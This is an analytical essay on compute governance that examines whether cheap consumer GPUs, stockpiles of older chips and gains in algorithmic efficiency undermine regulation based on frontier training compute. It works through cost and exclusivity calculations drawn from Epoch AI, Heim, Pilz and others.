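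The gap to the frontier is even larger. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Compute for internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Neither of the two runs from 2026 kept up that pace, as Covenant-72B falls within the 2025 range and the Agora run falls below it.

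Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible, and mainly doubts that anyone could gather enough hardware this decade. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulates proteins on its members' computers. At its peak it reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is too little compute to train a frontier model in 2026, but it matches the estimate for GPT-4's training run. It is therefore much more plausible that volunteers with ordinary hardware could get around a limit set at a fixed capability than a limit set at the frontier.

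A project of that size would also be hard to keep secret. A government that objected to the Agora or Covenant-72B run would have known whom to approach. The Agora run had a public dashboard and a central service that admitted each machine, and Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their results through Cloudflare, a large American internet company.

### Where sellers and regulators drew the line

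Nvidia separated gaming cards from AI chips for commercial reasons before governments did so for security. Since late 2017 the licence for its gaming-card software has prohibited use in data centres, with an exception for blockchain processing. *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions* (porby, 2023) describes such licensing as a way to force data-centre customers to buy the more expensive products, and proposes that regulators build on it. The licence matters to cloud companies, which Nvidia could sue or refuse to supply, but it would hardly deter a buyer already willing to break export law.

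Nvidia has also tried a technical limit. In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up gaming cards, it released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that halved its speed at mining Ethereum. The next month, Nvidia accidentally published a version of its software without the limiter. It added a stronger one to later cards, but by May 2022 miners had software that restored those cards' full mining speed. This is a discouraging precedent for blocking AI training on gaming cards. The protection lasted about a year, even though Nvidia had a commercial interest in making it work and had to block only one well-known calculation.

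In October 2023, the US set a performance limit on the gaming cards exempt from its export rules. The rules score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip not designed or marketed for data centres is exempt if its score is below 4,800. The RTX 4090, then Nvidia's top gaming card, scored about 5,300. Exporters could still apply to send such cards to China under a procedure that required them to notify the US government first.

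Nvidia responded as it did after the 2022 limits, by making weaker versions of its chips for China. The RTX 4090 D, introduced in December 2023, had about a tenth fewer cores and a score just under the 4,800 limit. The RTX 5090 D followed in January 2025, with AI performance reduced to stay below the same limit. In August 2025 Nvidia released another version of the 5090 D, with 24 GB of memory instead of 32.

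The ceiling limits the speed of each card but not how many a customer may buy. Someone in China who wants the computing power of 100 RTX 4090s can buy about 112 of the slower model. The rule therefore raises costs modestly and does little to prevent anyone from building a large cluster. It also restricts only exports, so someone in the United States can buy as many top gaming cards as shops will sell. The cards' small memories and slow links are a greater obstacle than the rule.

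### How wide is the gap?

Heim responded to the worry about ordinary hardware by telling Wiblin and Harris that compute governance targets "probably less than 1% of all chips". In reply to a question from Wiblin, he accepted that these chips would make up a larger share of computing power, because AI chips are so much faster. He added that a developer would need something like 100 times as many ordinary chips to make up for the difference in speed.

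That is a good reply for phones and laptops. A phone could not power or cool a 500-watt chip, and regulators can leave phones alone without losing much. But the reply hardly applies to the best gaming cards, which are also a small fraction of all chips and are far closer to the AI chips Heim had in mind. One H100 equals about five RTX 5090s in 16-bit speed, but only 2.4 by the measure in the export rules, because that measure counts the gaming card's faster mode.

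A contributor to a 2025 draft treaty that would restrict advanced AI worldwide made a similar estimate. The difference between an H100 and a top consumer GPU "probably isn't even 10x", the contributor wrote, and the desktop GPUs that Nvidia markets for AI are often within a factor of three of its data-centre chips. For laptops, the contributor guessed a factor of anywhere from 3 to 300, with no good study to cite. The specifications support the claim about gaming cards, at least for the H100, but the B200 is almost eleven times as fast as the RTX 5090. The gap therefore depends on which data-centre chip a regulator chooses for comparison.

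The contributor also thought a ban on the very best gaming cards would be tolerable, but a ban on laptops would be extremely costly or impossible. The drafters expected their treaty to cover the desktop GPUs that Nvidia sells for AI but left the exact definition of an AI chip to a future technical body.

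## Do stockpiles of older chips let their owners keep up?

Any rule on AI chips, however it defines them, will take effect after companies have already bought millions, and a government cannot easily recall or refit those chips. Critics therefore worry that a company or state could stockpile chips before the rules take effect and then train whatever it liked on unmonitored hardware. The stockpile's usefulness would depend on what its owner wants to train and how fast everyone else's computing power grows.

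### Stock and flow

Suppose the world's total AI computing capacity grows by a factor of g each year. After t years the total is gᵗ times as large, so the chips that existed at the start make up 1/gᵗ of it. If only a fraction s of them still work, their share is s/gᵗ.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its speed relative to an H100. About 16 million of these were running, assuming installation takes three months. The total roughly tripled during 2025. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

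The table below assumes that the total grows 2.5-fold a year and that all the old chips were new at the cutoff. It also assumes that chips last five years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, as Epoch AI does in its estimates of Nvidia's installed base.

| Years after the cutoff | Old chips' share if none fail | Old chips still working | Share after failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | almost all | 40% |
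| 2 | 16% | 98% | 16% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 91% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 75% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 50% | 0.5% |

In the first few years, an older stockpile's share of total computing power falls almost entirely because the total grows. Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100 of 2020, followed this pattern. Epoch AI estimates that Ampere chips supplied 87% of the computing power of Nvidia's installed AI chips in late 2022 and 21% in late 2024. The Ampere chips' combined computing power was slightly higher at the later date, but Nvidia had sold a very large number of H100s in the meantime.

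An owner's share can therefore shrink while its capacity hardly changes. At 30% of their peak speed, the Nvidia chips running at the end of 2022 could together have performed about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, enough for 100 training runs of GPT-4's size. Anyone who controlled 1% of them could have done one such run.

The decline in old chips' share of computing capacity also depends on the boom in chip sales. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and doubts that capacity can keep growing this fast for long unless AI greatly accelerates economic growth. If capacity grew only 1.5-fold a year, old chips would still make up 44% of the total after two years and 20% after four, not counting chip failures. If a treaty halted chip production, existing chips would be the entire supply.

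### How long chips last and what they cost to run

Estimates of a chip's lifetime range from three years to more than nine. Epoch AI assumes five years, a midpoint between two results. In a cluster of 18,688 Nvidia GPUs observed for six years, each chip averaged 2.9 years between failures. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days, or about one per chip every nine years. Not every failure destroys a chip, so lifetimes may be longer than either figure.

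Chip companies and their customers say that AI chips last for many years. Nvidia's chief financial officer said in late 2025 that GPUs shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilization, according to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025). The blogger Goedecke has collected similar statements from Amazon's cloud division, which said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, and from Google, which has said that its eight-year-old TPUs are in constant use. All three companies benefit if investors believe that chips last.

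Some investors doubt that older chips stay valuable for long. A partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates told Tully (2026) that the hardware can become worthless in as little as three years. Michael Burry, an investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, estimated that large technology companies would understate the depreciation of their chips by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Fortune (2025) reports both this estimate and a reply from the research firm Alpine Macro, which argued that new software also improves the performance of older chips such as the A100.

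This dispute is about how long a chip earns enough to justify its price, but how long it works matters more to a regulator. A chip that a cloud company has written off can still train a model. If companies did replace their chips after three years, they might sell many of the old ones to buyers who would be harder for regulators to track. Epoch AI calculates that second-hand chips would then make up less than a twelfth of the total computing power of Nvidia's chips.

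Older chips use more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, with a combined rated power of over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 670 watts each. An A100 draws up to 400 watts but is less than a third as fast as an H100, so matching one H100 with A100s takes almost 1,300 watts.

The extra electricity cost of using older chips would not deter a determined owner. A training run of GPT-4's size would take about 27,500 A100s 90 days. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, and if the whole site draws twice the chips' rated power, the electricity would cost about $5 million, compared with $2.6 million on H100s. Chips of this age also still rent for a median of $1.60 an hour, about twenty times the cost of an A100's electricity, including cooling and other overheads.

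### What an old stockpile can still train

Suppose a company owns just enough chips to complete a frontier training run in 90 days and cannot buy more. If frontier compute doubles every six months, as it did for notable models before 2023, a frontier run two years later would be 16 times as large and would take the company 1,440 days, or about four years. The current growth rate is probably higher. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four- to sixfold. At fivefold growth, the later run would be 25 times as large and would take the company more than six years, by which time most of its chips would probably have failed.

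Stockpiles fall behind somewhat more slowly when compared with the largest computing sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, and Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At those rates, a company whose chips matched the largest site would have between a sixth and an eleventh of the leader's capacity two years later.

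The same chips become more useful for repeating the original run. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every year, then two years later the company can match its original model in about 23 days. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the central estimate in several studies of language models, the company can do it in ten days.

The company can also wait until better algorithms bring later models within its reach. Let f be the yearly growth in frontier compute and a the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency. A frontier model trained t years after the cutoff uses fᵗ times as much compute as the company's original run. By year T, algorithms have improved for another T − t years, so matching that model takes only fᵗ/aᵀ⁻ᵗ times the original compute. The company can do this in 90 days once the ratio falls to one. Solving for the age of the newest model it can match gives:

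T − t = T × ln f / (ln f + ln a)

If frontier compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic progress is threefold a year, the company would keep training better models but fall about seven months further behind the frontier every year. Five years after the cutoff, it could match models that were three years old, if all its chips still worked.

### Scharre's projection for developers denied new chips

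Scharre's 2024 report covers a milder restriction, in which a developer can buy as many old chips as it can afford but no better ones. Its hardware stays at the level of 2020, when Nvidia released the A100, while price-performance for everyone else doubles every 2.1 years. The restricted developer's cost penalty grows at the same rate, from about twofold in 2022 to nearly fourfold in 2024 and tenfold in 2027. A frontier model that costs a leading developer $1.5 billion in 2026 would cost the restricted developer more than $10 billion.

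Scharre nevertheless expects restricted developers to reach any given capability only two to three years after the frontier, because they still benefit from better algorithms. He assumes that algorithms improve three times as fast as hardware. A restricted developer that spends as much as the leader did can therefore match a frontier model after a third of the time between when its own hardware stopped improving and when the model was released. The delay is two years for a 2026 model and three years for a 2029 model.

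Scharre's examples of falling costs look too favourable to the restricted developer. In one, a model that costs $10 billion in 2026 costs $50 million by 2030, a 200-fold fall that he attributes entirely to algorithms. At his rate of one halving every 8.4 months, algorithms alone would cut the cost about 52-fold in four years, to roughly $200 million. A 200-fold fall also requires hardware improvements, which this developer cannot get. Scharre is also inconsistent about when hardware progress stops, giving 2020 in the text and 2022 in the chart captions. The later date would make the penalty in 2027 about fivefold instead of tenfold.

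The projection also assumes that export controls work perfectly, which exaggerates the penalty. It further assumes that a developer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them, which understates the penalty. Scharre acknowledges that linking a very large number of old chips is a serious engineering problem. The short delay depends most on algorithms remaining public.

### Chinese stocks and DeepSeek-V3

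Chinese firms are the main real-world example of developers cut off from new American chips. Scharre reports that they bought about 100,000 A800s and H800s, the versions of the A100 and H100 that Nvidia sold in China until the US banned them in October 2023. Both connect to other chips more slowly than the originals but have the same peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. By that measure, the purchase was equivalent to between 32,000 and 100,000 H100s, depending on the mix.

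At most, these chips matched the computing power of one leading American company at the time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If Chinese firms had bought nothing else, together they would have had at most a seventeenth of OpenAI's capacity by the end of 2025. Yet the same chips, linked in one cluster and running at 30% of their peak speed, could perform between 7 × 10²⁵ and 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, roughly four to twelve times the compute used to train GPT-4.

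The figure of 100,000 understates the computing power available to Chinese developers because it leaves out the A100s they bought before the first controls, smuggled chips and capacity rented from foreign cloud companies. They have also obtained newer chips made by Huawei. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

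DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is the best-known case of a strong model trained on restricted hardware. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, while Llama 3.1 405B took about 30.84 million on H100s. About 1,300 H800s could complete DeepSeek's run in 90 days. That is little more than 1% of the A800s and H800s sold to Chinese firms, so a much smaller stockpile would have been enough for this run.

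The 2.788 million hours cover only the final run. They leave out the experiments behind the model's design, any failed runs and the computing power needed to serve users afterwards, all of which can be large. Scharre estimated that the final run for the biggest models of early 2024 cost tens of millions of dollars, and that earlier runs and experiments brought the total to around $100 million.

DeepSeek-V3 is also weak evidence about old chips, because the H800 belongs to the same generation as the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. DeepSeek showed that a firm with a modest number of fairly recent chips could train a model close to the frontier. A firm that still depended on A100s in 2027 would be in a much worse position.

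A fixed stockpile may also make it harder to discover better algorithms. Josephson's team distinguished improvements that help at any scale from those that help only in large runs. In a test on a small model with 165 million parameters, three improvements of the first kind together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The team attributes a 10- to 50-fold gain in large models to the transformer, whose benefit depends on scale. On this view, the owner of a small stockpile can copy published methods but will discover fewer of the important ones.

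Tom Davidson, another researcher, objects that developers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few laboratories can afford frontier runs. DeepSeek's success also counts against a strong version of Josephson's claim. Josephson classifies DeepSeek's most important methods as needing scale, yet its engineers developed or adapted them with far less hardware than their American rivals had.

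### Chips outside a monitoring scheme

Shavit's 2023 monitoring scheme would prevent new secret stockpiles by tracking chips from the factory. At the time, fewer than two dozen plants could make sufficiently advanced chips. Inspectors would count the chips as they left, and whoever held a chip would be responsible for it until it reached its final owner. A directory would link the chip's permanent ID to that owner, who would have to report any resale or damage. Inspectors would investigate any owner's claim that a large number of chips had been destroyed.

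None of these measures would find chips sold before the directory existed. Shavit expected those chips to matter less as newer ones improved. Until then, inspectors could miss training runs small enough to be done on them. For example, someone who gathered 10,000 unregistered A100s could perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, about a third of the compute used to train GPT-4. Frontier training runs exceed what these older chips can do by more each year, but better algorithms also make the models that can be trained on them more capable.

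Some new chips would go unmonitored too. Scientists also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish such work from training a neural network. Until someone finds one, inspectors would have to let owners run a fraction of their chips without the logging firmware.

The stock-and-flow model suggests that new chips with built-in controls could make up most of the world's computing power fairly quickly. If every new chip had the controls and total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the controls would cover 60% of computing power after one year and 84% after two. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, spread at a similar speed, rising from 3% of the computing power of the company's installed chips in early 2023 to 77% in late 2024.

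The earlier steps are likely to take longer. Engineers have to develop the mechanism, governments have to require it and manufacturers have to include it in a new generation of chips. Meanwhile the stock of chips without it keeps growing. At the end of 2022, Nvidia's installed AI chips were equivalent to about 860,000 H100s. By the end of 2025, all manufacturers together had sold the equivalent of 20 million. The earlier figure omits other manufacturers' chips, but even allowing for those, a mechanism introduced in 2026 would leave many times as much computing power uncovered as one introduced in 2023. At 30% of peak speed, 20 million H100s could complete about 90 training runs the size of Grok 4's in 90 days. Shavit urged governments and chipmakers to start early because delay adds to the uncovered stock.

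At the end of 2025, most of this uncovered computing power belonged to the five large technology companies that Epoch AI tracks. A government could easily identify these companies and require them to report large training runs, without changing their chips. The other 29%, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, belonged to many smaller owners. One percent of that share would be enough to repeat GPT-4's training run in about two weeks.

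## How does the reply that the frontier keeps moving work?

The main reply to the objection about cheap chips is that these chips also help the largest developers. While smaller developers catch up with old capabilities, the largest move on to new ones, so a regulator who watches the largest developers will still see the most capable models first.

### From data to compute

This reply came later than the proposals it is used to defend. Heim argued in *Transformative AI and Compute* (October 2021) that compute might be easier to govern than talent, ideas or data, but his chapter on governance did not discuss falling costs as a threat. He did predict that publicly funded research groups could not compete unless they spent far more on hardware. When a reader asked how certain he was, he said he would change his mind if algorithms turned out to matter more.

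Heim and Anderljung (2022) had published the key figures by August 2022 in *Future of Compute Review*, their evidence to a British government review. The compute used to train notable models had doubled every six months, while GPU price-performance had doubled only every 2.5 years. Over the 12 years they considered, hardware improving at that rate would have provided about 28 times as much compute per dollar, but training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million. They used the comparison to show that the growth came mostly from higher spending, rather than to answer an objection. They doubted that spending could keep growing in this way, because the cost would soon exceed economic limits.

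The argument came from a paper about data. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) asked whether firms with large datasets would lose their advantage to newcomers if AI systems could learn as much from less data. They found that better data efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less data, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given dataset yields better performance, which also benefits firms with large datasets. If everyone uses the same algorithms, the ranking of firms stays the same.

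Heim applied this argument to chips in his June 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris. After Wiblin argued that people would be able to train dangerous models on home computers in about ten years, Heim recommended Tucker's 2020 paper on data and told listeners to "replace 'data' with 'compute.'" Pilz and colleagues developed the argument in full in November 2023, crediting Tucker's paper with many of the ideas, and published a peer-reviewed version in April 2025.

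### One curve, two effects

Pilz and colleagues describe training as two conversions. First, a developer turns an investment of i dollars into a compute budget of b FLOP. How much compute the money buys depends on hardware price-performance, f_h:

b = f_h(i)

The developer then turns the compute budget into a model with performance p. How good the model is depends on algorithmic efficiency, f_a:

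p = f_a(b)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives the relationship between money and performance, which is compute efficiency:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Over time, the same amount of money buys more FLOP, and the same number of FLOP produces a better model.

Performance here means a technical measurement, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the real world, such as writing a working program. Performance improves smoothly as compute grows, but a capability may appear suddenly once performance passes a certain level.

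On a graph of performance against investment, compute efficiency is a rising curve, and each year's progress moves the whole curve up and to the left. A given level of performance therefore costs less, which is the access effect, and a given budget buys a better model, which is the performance effect. Both effects describe the same shift, so neither can happen without the other, and the progress that lets a small company train last year's best model also lets a large company train something better.

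The access effect can be very strong. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a smaller company and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor gets there first, then the company, then the individual. By then, the large investor has a much more capable model.

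The conclusion that the large investor stays ahead follows almost directly from the assumptions. If everyone faces the same curve and it always slopes upwards, whoever spends the most has the best model, however fast the curve moves. The equations do not determine how large the lead is or whether it matters. Answering those questions requires numbers, and Pilz and colleagues present their graphs as purely conceptual.

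### A worked example

Heim told Wiblin and Harris that the compute needed for a given result roughly halves every year as algorithms improve, and that hardware price-performance roughly doubles every two years. Together, these rates multiply what a dollar of training achieves by 2 × √2, or about 2.8, each year.

Suppose one developer spends $1 million on its best training run each year and another spends $100 million. The table shows the effective compute of each run, measured by what it would have cost to match that run with year 0 hardware and algorithms. The last column shows the cost in each year of matching the larger developer's year 0 model.

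| Year | Effective compute of the $1 million developer | Effective compute of the $100 million developer | Cost of matching the best model of year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $8 million | $800 million | $12.5 million |
| 4 | $64 million | $6.4 billion | $1.6 million |
| 4.4 | $100 million | $10 billion | $1 million |
| 6 | $512 million | $51 billion | $195,000 |

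The larger developer has a hundredfold lead in every row. Yet the smaller one can match the original model after 4.4 years. In general, if the leader spends R times as much and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a capability stays exclusive for

T = ln R / ln g

years. Each later model also stays out of the smaller developer's reach for 4.4 years, so it can match the leader's year-3 model in year 7.4. A developer with $10 million can match any of the leader's models after 2.2 years, and one with $100,000 after 6.6.

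Heim estimated that in seven or eight years, someone with $100,000 could train a GPT-4 if these trends continued. He thought it would probably take longer, because good ideas may become harder to find and the figure for algorithmic progress came from image recognition. Wiblin replied that such obstacles make little difference when costs fall exponentially. At the example's rates, a task four times harder than expected would become affordable only 1.3 years later.

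More recent estimates of efficiency growth imply a shorter period of exclusivity. If hardware improves 49% a year and algorithms improve threefold, a hundredfold lead in spending keeps a capability exclusive for 3.1 years. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the same lead keeps it exclusive for only 1.7 years.

### Growing budgets and secret methods

The example assumes constant budgets, but leading developers have greatly increased theirs. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and GPT-4 up to $100 million in 2023. They also cite a longer-term trend in which large investors doubled their spending on training compute every two years. If the leader in the example increased its spending at that rate while the smaller developer still spent $1 million, the gap between them would grow from 100-fold to 800-fold in six years. The best model of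 year 6 would then stay exclusive for 6.4 years instead of 4.4.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, assume faster rates, with leading developers' spending growing 3.6-fold a year and efficiency 3.9-fold. At those rates, each year's best model stays exclusive for about 11 months longer than the previous year's.

Growth in the leader's budget does not change how fast the cost of the original capability falls, so the smaller developer can still train the year-0 model after 4.4 years. Extra spending by the leader widens its lead and makes the smaller developer wait longer for later models, but it does not delay access to an existing capability.

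Suppose hardware costs halve every two years and the compute needed to match a given model halves every year. Complete secrecy about algorithms would then delay a smaller developer much longer than a complete freeze on its hardware. If the developer benefited from cheaper hardware but learned nothing about better algorithms, it would need 13.3 years to match the original model. If it had all the new algorithms but a government kept its hardware at the level of year 0, it would need 6.6 years. It would also need 6.6 years if it had cheaper hardware but learned only enough about algorithms to halve its compute needs every two years.

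Developers have become less open, though complete secrecy is unlikely. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expected methods to keep spreading through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. They noted two other advantages that smaller developers may lack. Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own chips, which probably cost them less than they charge outsiders. Leading developers might also one day use their best models to speed up research on hardware and algorithms.

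Secret methods may contribute less to the lead than this suggests. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), progress at the frontier came mostly from training compute, which grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while algorithms known to everyone improved efficiency 7.5-fold. Methods specific to one developer made only a modest difference at the frontier but mattered much more below it, where developers differed by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they needed for the same capability. At the example's rates, a developer at a 61-fold disadvantage would need almost four years to make it up. If this is right, a leading laboratory's secrecy does less to protect its own position than to delay others from copying its older models cheaply.

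### When more compute stops helping

A hundredfold lead in compute matters little if both developers' models are already good enough for the task. Pilz and colleagues accept that such performance ceilings weaken their argument. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, and a voice-controlled device that needs to recognise only a few commands gains nothing from a larger vocabulary. Better efficiency no longer helps the leader much once it reaches a ceiling, but smaller developers keep improving until they catch up. Pilz and colleagues also say that diminishing returns could have a similar effect even without an obvious ceiling.

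Gundlach and colleagues argue that returns do diminish this fast. They use a scaling law for language models in which L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and C is effective compute:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The example also assumes that a dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP. The two developers then start with losses of 1.99 and 1.84, a gap of 0.15. Ten years later their losses are 1.76 and 1.73, a gap of 0.03, even though one still has a hundred times as much effective compute as the other.

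A growing budget postpones this convergence but does not prevent it. In Gundlach and colleagues' formula, if two developers start with the same budget and only one increases its spending, the gap between them is widest after about three years. It then closes, because the leader's extra compute achieves less and less while the other developer is still making easy gains. They conclude that more capital alone may not sustain a large advantage in the long run. If so, the moving frontier is a much weaker defence than it appears, since a regulator could watch the largest developers closely while many others trained models that were nearly as good.

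How much this matters depends on whether loss is the right thing to measure. In the same example, the difference between the two developers' removable losses shrinks towards zero, but the leader's is always about half the smaller developer's, because 100^0.155 is about 2. For some uses, this ratio matters more than the difference. Tucker and colleagues calculated that a system that succeeds 99% of the time completes an average of 99 tasks before its first failure, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time completes 999. That small improvement in accuracy makes the second system ten times as useful to someone who needs long stretches of work without a mistake. Heim similarly argued that nobody will deploy a self-driving car that is 98% good.

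Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. If two developers' effective compute grows exponentially, one faster than the other, the gap between them eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score out of 100. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if performance rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, provided performance follows a reasonably regular curve. Very few useful measures rise that slowly. For example, the length of task a model can complete appears to grow as a power of training compute, so the leader's advantage on it would last.

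Both kinds of measure can apply to the same activity, as they do in chess. Engines may keep improving for a long time, and stronger ones will keep beating weaker ones. But any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to defeat humans has no use for a better engine.

Many dangerous capabilities resemble the contest against a human champion. If a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, most of the harm is already possible, and a better model adds little. Fogelson and colleagues expect many developers with small budgets to cross such thresholds eventually. Denying them chips would delay this but not prevent it, as long as they still benefit from some progress in hardware or algorithms. The leader's advantage should last longer where attackers face opponents who adapt, as in cybersecurity. Even on performance measures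 with an upper limit, the gap may widen for years before it narrows, so a regulator could wrongly conclude that the lead was permanent.

### Released models and small dangerous ones

Pilz and colleagues first assume that people can use only the models they train themselves, then consider what happens if they can use someone else's. A company that offers its model through an online service can still monitor customers and cut them off. If it publishes the model's parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023, it permanently gives up that control. A competitor or foreign government that steals the parameters also avoids the cost of training.

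The 2020 paper by Tucker and colleagues helps explain why a release is so different from an ordinary gain in efficiency. In one of its models, better data efficiency multiplies everyone's data by the same factor, which preserves a hundredfold lead. In another, it adds the same amount to everyone's data, as when a system reuses what it learned from another dataset, and the lead shrinks. Suppose a released model gives both developers in the example a head start worth $100 million of training. Their effective compute rises from $1 million and $100 million to $101 million and $200 million, so the hundredfold lead becomes about twofold. Real developers cannot combine training runs this neatly, but the reply relies on everyone's compute being multiplied, and an open-weight model works more like addition.

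The reply also depends on dangerous capabilities appearing first in the largest training runs. Pilz and colleagues thought most would, because they expected these capabilities to need large general-purpose models, but they acknowledged exceptions among specialised models. The first version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3. At Gundlach and colleagues' price, that much compute costs $1,000. Similar tools could be important in designing biological weapons, and monitoring the largest data centres would not reveal who was developing the tools.

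Even when a danger appears first in a large model, its developer may not notice. Pilz and colleagues warned that without rigorous testing, some dangerous capabilities may be discovered only after a model is widely available. The largest developers' lead gives them a chance to discover a problem early only if they look for it.

### Which target does the reply defend?

Sastry and colleagues, including Heim and Pilz, repeated the reply in February 2024 in a discussion of the limits of compute governance. They said compute governance works best when a capability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when training requires a large data centre. Long-run trends are slowly weakening all three conditions. They wrote that training a model to a given level of performance becomes "somewhat less governable" each year.

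Compute controls also have limits unrelated to the frontier. Specialised models may be dangerous without much compute, which is why President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general threshold. People can also cheaply modify a model that someone else has trained. With $200 and one GPU, researchers removed the safety features from Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had spent considerable effort making safe. Controls on large clusters may not affect someone who needs only a few answers from a finished model. Buyers cut off from AI chips can smuggle them, rent them abroad or use larger numbers of weaker ones, and in time a country such as China might build a supply chain without American involvement.

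Growth at the frontier is a good reply only to the worry that progress in hardware and algorithms will leave regulators with nothing useful to watch, and only for the most capable models. It does not address any of the points above. As long as additional compute keeps producing better models, a government that wants to know who is training the best ones can still look for the largest concentrations of compute, however cheap each chip becomes. Falling costs alone would not take the lead from the largest developers, though only evidence can show whether they have kept it since 2023.

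For a fixed capability, the same equations support the critics. If efficiency keeps improving at a steady rate, they also show roughly how long the capability will stay exclusive. Under Heim's rates, a government that wanted to keep a $100 million capability from everyone with only $1 million to spend would have a little over four years after the first developer achieved it. The leader's later models might help with defence, but they would not make the original capability less dangerous or more expensive to copy.

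Pilz and colleagues concluded that watching the biggest spenders can deal with the worst dangers "at least for a time", provided that those dangers come from the most capable models. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a shorter account of the work, Heim and Pilz called the interval before many others can reproduce a capability the "critical period". They wanted large developers to warn governments about what was coming, and thought governments might sometimes need to "buy time" by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute. Heim had similarly told Wiblin in June 2023 that the growth of frontier compute would provide some more years, loosely mentioning 10, 20 or 30. The worked example gives a shorter period for a capability that initially costs $100 million. The period would reach 20 years only with a much larger gap in spending,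 slower progress or a good deal of secrecy.

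## Has the frontier stayed out of reach since 2023?

As of December 2026, the largest developers have kept their lead by spending far more than almost anyone else can, as Pilz and colleagues expected. The critics were also right that the models of 2023 would become cheap to train, which happened somewhat sooner than Heim's figures implied.

### What the largest training runs cost

GPT-4's training run took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 25 times as much, and Epoch AI lists it as the largest known run. Between those two releases the record grew about fourfold a year, at the low end of Epoch AI's range for frontier models. Developers have since trained stronger models without publishing the compute, and one of those models probably used more than Grok 4.

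Enough chips already exist for much larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 30% of its peak speed, the site could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, enough for seven training runs the size of Grok 4's or 170 the size of GPT-4's. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have more than twice that capacity by January 2028.

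Each year, the cost of frontier training has risen 3.5-fold while its compute has risen fivefold, because each dollar buys more computation. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates and finds that the most expensive run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, or hundreds of millions of dollars. These estimates include only the cost of energy and of the share of the chips' working life that the run uses up. A newcomer renting H100s at Lambda's October 2026 price of $3.99 an hour would pay about $1.9 billion to repeat Grok 4's run.

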